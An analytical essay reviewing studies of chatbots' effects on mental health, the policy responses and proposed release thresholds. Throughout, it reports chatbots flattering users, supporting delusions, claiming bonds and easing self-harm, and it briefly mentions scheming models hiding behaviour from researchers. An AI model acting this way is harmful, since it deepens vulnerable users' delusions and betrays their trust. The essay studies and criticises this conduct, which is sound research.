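OpenAI's figures vary a lot with the method. On difficult conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies, an automated grader scored the new model 92% compliant, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other in just 71% to 77% of cases, so the 92% score mostly shows that the model follows OpenAI's rules, and a good psychiatrist might dispute those rules.

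Shen and colleagues, in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026), tested ChatGPT in August 2025, before the change. Clinicians judged whether each reply was appropriate without knowing which version had written it. The odds of an inappropriate reply to prompts with psychotic content were about 26 times as high as for ordinary prompts on the free version, and about nine times as high on the paid version with GPT-5.

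Most outside tests find that newer models behave better, but their estimates of the improvement differ. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Research assistants copied its messages into the ChatGPT website and graded the replies. GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, which still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per reply.

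The same team tested GPT-5 through the interface programmers use. In mid-August 2025, bad behaviours outnumbered good ones by about ten to one. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name hadn't changed. OpenAI's new model dates from 3 October, so the update may be the reason, but the study doesn't establish this.

After the change, Common Sense Media, an American charity that rates media for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test ChatGPT and three rivals, using teen accounts and protections where the companies offered them. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that the chatbots handled explicit mentions of suicide much better than before but did badly when symptoms came out gradually over a long conversation. They also often missed signs of eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

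Later tests conflict on whether newer models are safer. 404 Media describes an experiment in which researchers took chatbots through 116 turns with a user who believed that reality was a simulation. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer. But *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on its questions about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5 gave harmful replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. The study seems to come from the developer of Ash, a mental health chatbot that gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time, so the results need independent replication.

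The most realistic test uses conversations that went wrong. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, collected chat logs from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm. They cut out 589 stretches of conversation, gave them to newer models and had another model grade what each would have said next. The share of replies showing each kind of behaviour was:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
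|---|---|---|
| Supporting or sharing in a delusion | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Flattering the user or the user's ideas | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Claiming a bond with the user, or similar | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Making self-harm or violence easier | 6.7% | under 1% |

These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers chose stretches of conversation where the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o may also have looked worse because it was continuing conversations it had mostly written itself. The improvement is still large, but it wasn't steady, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had supported delusions in only 32.3% of replies. It also didn't extend to every company, as Gemini 2.5 Pro supported delusions in 64.1% of replies.

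AI models still respond less safely in long conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. People in the worst cases had often sent thousands of messages.

These tests are good evidence that developers can make harmful replies much rarer within a year or two, but none of them followed users, so they don't show whether fewer people became ill. A model that gives a third as many harmful replies might cause a third as much harm, or nearly as much as before if one confirming reply is enough to start a delusion.

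### Age limits, breaks, labels and lessons

Other measures are popular with lawmakers but have much less evidence behind them. In late 2025, after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, the companion app Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats. No published study seems to show whether its teenage users are better off or moved to another app. Parental controls also depend on a parent switching them on. Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told a Senate committee that about 7 in 10 teenagers used AI chatbots and that only 37% of their parents knew.

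An age limit can also leave children with less protection if they get around it. Anthropic requires users to be adults, so in 2025 it offered no version of Claude with special safeguards for teenagers. However, Claude's ordinary safeguards are fairly good. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested it with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds, it offered crisis help and stayed on the subject when testers tried to change it.

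OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions, but it published no test of whether people then stop. Gambling researchers have tested similar pop-up messages, mostly in laboratories, and found moderate effects. Those results are mildly encouraging, but reminders may work less well on a user who believes he has a secret mission, because he has a stronger reason to continue than someone playing a slot machine.

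Labels don't seem to make AI much less persuasive, and they can also mislead. In a study of nearly 5,000 people published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that an "AI-generated" label made both true and false headlines less believable. Provenance marks such as C2PA work only if platforms show them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was artificial.

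Teaching people to recognise manipulation has a small effect. For a 2022 study, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short YouTube adverts explaining tactics such as scapegoating and false choices. Viewers did about 5% better at identifying the tactic in a test question. Critics who reanalysed experiments on games that teach similar lessons found that players had mostly become readier to call any news false, including true news. None of these lessons was designed for a chatbot that talks to someone for weeks, and people who recognise a guilt trip can still be swayed by it.

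### Who already works on this

Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on psychological harm from AI. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them in technical roles, but his count doesn't show how many studied users' mental health.

OpenAI's grants give a rough comparison of funding for the two kinds of risk. In December 2023 it offered $10 million for outside research on controlling superhuman AI. Two years later it offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health. One company's grants don't represent a whole field, and OpenAI also spends money internally. More than 170 clinicians helped with its October changes, far more than any university project on the subject has had.

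Kirgis and colleagues complain that developers and researchers have invested heavily in measuring AI capabilities but not in studying the effects of long personal conversations with AI on people. Their own study illustrates the problem, because they had the resources for only 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

But these harms get plenty of political attention. By Moore and colleagues' count, the US Congress held five hearings in 2025 that covered chatbots' risks to mental health, and 42 states demanded that companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs".

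Consumer protection, medicine and content moderation each address some of these harms. Consumer law mostly acts after someone has been hurt, and it works best when the injury is easy to prove. It gives companies a strong reason to prevent suicides but a weaker reason to look for a slow decline in people's judgement.

Medical regulators check products that companies sell as treatments. ChatGPT isn't sold as one, so people can use it as a therapist even though no regulator has checked how well it works for that. Even products designed for therapy may not be safe. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps and finds that the apps were often no safer than general chatbots.

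*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched an American health system's records and found notes of chatbots making psychosis worse for 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis, or about one in 7,700. These cases were most common among people in their first episode. The researchers say their figure agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but OpenAI didn't count how many people ChatGPT had made worse. The hospital figure could be low because the harm is rare, or because few doctors asked about chatbots and recorded the answers.

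Content moderation is a much larger field. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in January 2024 that about 40,000 people at Meta worked on safety and security. But moderators deal mainly with content that other people can see and report, and no one else sees a user's private conversation with a chatbot.

Suicide prevention and child safety are therefore no longer very neglected. Delusions in adults, dependence and the slow loss of independent judgement are still neglected, and an additional researcher would contribute most there. This partly supports both arguments, because public pressure does work, but it works on the cases that reach the news.

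### Incentives, cheap tests and sycophancy as an alignment problem

Commercial pressure is the best reason to doubt that developers will do enough about these harms without outside work. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot, so a company that removes flattery risks losing users. The Decoder describes the October changes as a shift away from OpenAI's earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. The pressure is weaker in biology because hardly any revenue depends on helping people make weapons, although refusing legitimate biologists has some commercial cost.

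Companies also have a financial reason to prevent these harms, since lawsuits are expensive. Some safeguards also do little to make a product less appealing. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT "safety summaries", which help it recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. In the company's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. Companies have the least incentive to limit the features that people enjoy most, such as warmth and praise.

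Starting to measure these harms also takes little time or equipment. Moore and colleagues have published their code and the shorter conversations, so any developer can run the test on a new model. Google has released everything needed to repeat its manipulation experiments, according to King. By contrast, a laboratory trial of biological uplift takes months and a lot of equipment.

Tests that are easy to run can mislead, however. Most researchers test models through the API, but Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved about twice as badly there as on the website, where it referred people to outside help 40 times as often. One simulated user kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, and ChatGPT cheerfully went along with it. A test that only counts referrals would have scored the conversation as a success.

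Some researchers also study sycophancy because it is a clear case of a model learning something its developers didn't want, in products that millions of people use. Alignment researchers mostly worry about future systems that deceive people or resist control, which are hard to study before they exist. With sycophancy, they can test a fix now and see what else it changes. One finding is that resistance to pressure and resistance to evidence share internal components, and results like this might matter for more dangerous behaviour.

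If such lessons carry over, time spent on sycophancy also helps somewhat with preventing catastrophes. OpenAI says it may explore methods similar to its safety summaries for biology and cybersecurity. But nobody has shown that the lessons carry over to a system that hides its goals, since a scheming model might conceal its behavior from researchers in a way that a flattering model doesn't.

People also aren't interchangeable. Hiring a psychiatrist doesn't take a virologist away from biosecurity, though it does use money that could have paid for one. The conflict is sharper inside companies, where the same staff may work on both problems. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team works against misuse and also leads the effort to handle emotional support conversations properly, so a week that an engineer there spends building a detector for delusions is unavailable for building one for weapons.

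### Free speech, paternalism and what users would lose

Rules about persuasion can easily become rules about opinions. If a government decides which of a chatbot's political arguments are manipulative, it can also suppress arguments it dislikes. American courts take this risk seriously, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. But that year another judge declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, and the case settled before a higher court could decide.

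The free speech objection is strongest against laws on political persuasion. It is weak against a company that trains its own model to stop confirming delusions, because nobody has a right to be flattered by ChatGPT. But a few companies that decide how their models talk to a billion people have a lot of power over opinion, even if they mean well, and more work on "healthy" influence could increase that power.

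Paternalism is a more serious problem for ordinary users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and some described losing a companion. OpenAI temporarily brought the model back for paying customers. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether newer models were colder. They ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm, and an automated judge scored every reply out of 10.

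GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini had similar empathy scores, at 8.73 and 8.83. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting crises, especially in a scenario about a minor who self-harmed, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini gave riskier advice. With a user who had panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for safe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

Keeman and Keeman go too far in concluding that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for lost empathy. All the empathy scores were close to the top of the scale, so the judge may have been unable to tell good responses from excellent ones, and people who had talked to GPT-4o every day probably noticed things that a ten-turn script can't measure. Their loss was real to them and should count as a harm. But they weren't necessarily better off with GPT-4o, because a harmful dependence would also feel like strong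 attachment.

Advice to avoid chatbots altogether also has a downside. Common Sense Media recommends that teenagers not use them for emotional support, and it repeated this in a later press release about its assessment of ChatGPT, despite "meaningful progress". But its 2025 tests measured the chatbots' replies, not what happened to teenagers afterwards. A teenager with a good therapist loses nothing by following the advice, but for one who has nobody to talk to, it isn't clear that talking to no one is safer than using an imperfect chatbot.

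Limits on persuasion could also remove some of its benefits. A threshold based only on how far a model can shift beliefs would count GPT-4's success in reducing belief in conspiracy theories as a danger. A useful threshold would also have to consider honesty and likely harm, which makes it harder to write.

Finally, adding tests for psychological harm could weaken safety frameworks. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm that delays a release. With three tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With ten, it is about 40%. Managers who see alarms that often will look for ways around them, and may then ignore an alarm about biological risks. This is a good reason to keep psychological harm out of the rules on extreme events, but a company can still work on it with separate tests, separate staff and less drastic consequences than a halted release.

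### Options between neglect and a full threshold

The easiest option is for AI companies to publish their figures on users' mental health on a fixed schedule, as Steven Adler has called on them to do. OpenAI has published its estimates once, in October 2025, which isn't enough to show a trend. Companies could choose flattering definitions, so outsiders would also need to see the method.

Kirgis and colleagues want companies to give researchers an automated way to test the same chatbot the public uses, and to be open about model updates. This would cost a company little and would fix the main weakness of outside audits. Without these changes, a researcher may spend six months testing a model that users no longer have.

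The European code of practice already requires signatories to report serious harm to a person's mental health, but this depends on someone noticing the link between the harm and AI. Shen's team, as quoted by Psychiatric News, says clinicians should routinely ask patients about chatbot use, and the researchers who searched hospital records make a similar recommendation. Asking this in psychiatric interviews would do more to show how common the harm is than further news stories would.

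A separate threshold for accumulated harm would be more ambitious. It would measure how much harm a model does across all its users in a year, whereas existing thresholds are based on what someone could do by misusing a model. Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk supports the general idea, and Google has left room to add lower levels for more kinds of harm, but no leading developer appears to have adopted such a threshold.

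Such a threshold could work through staged releases. Suppose ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI gives an update to a random 1% of them, or 12 million people, and compares them with another 12 million who keep the old model. If 0.07% of the second group show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, that is 8,400 people. If the update raises the rate to 0.08%, the first group has 9,600. The gap of 1,200 is about nine times what chance would typically produce:

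$$\frac{9{,}600 - 8{,}400}{\sqrt{9{,}600 + 8{,}400}} \approx 9$$

Released to everyone, the update would add about 120,000 flagged people a week.

The comparison is also less affected by false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags some healthy people will do so in both groups, so extra cases among people using the updated model would still suggest that the update caused them. The comparison could mislead if the new model only got people to talk more openly about symptoms they already had, so clinicians would have to read a sample of the conversations. It would also miss harm that takes years to develop.

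Someone would still have to decide how many extra cases should stop a release. With 12 million people in each group, even trivial differences show up, so a company that stopped for any detectable increase would hardly ever release anything. Stopping only for thousands of deaths would repeat the existing rule. Whoever sets the threshold also has to account for the people the update helps, and a company that profits from the release is a poor choice to set it alone.
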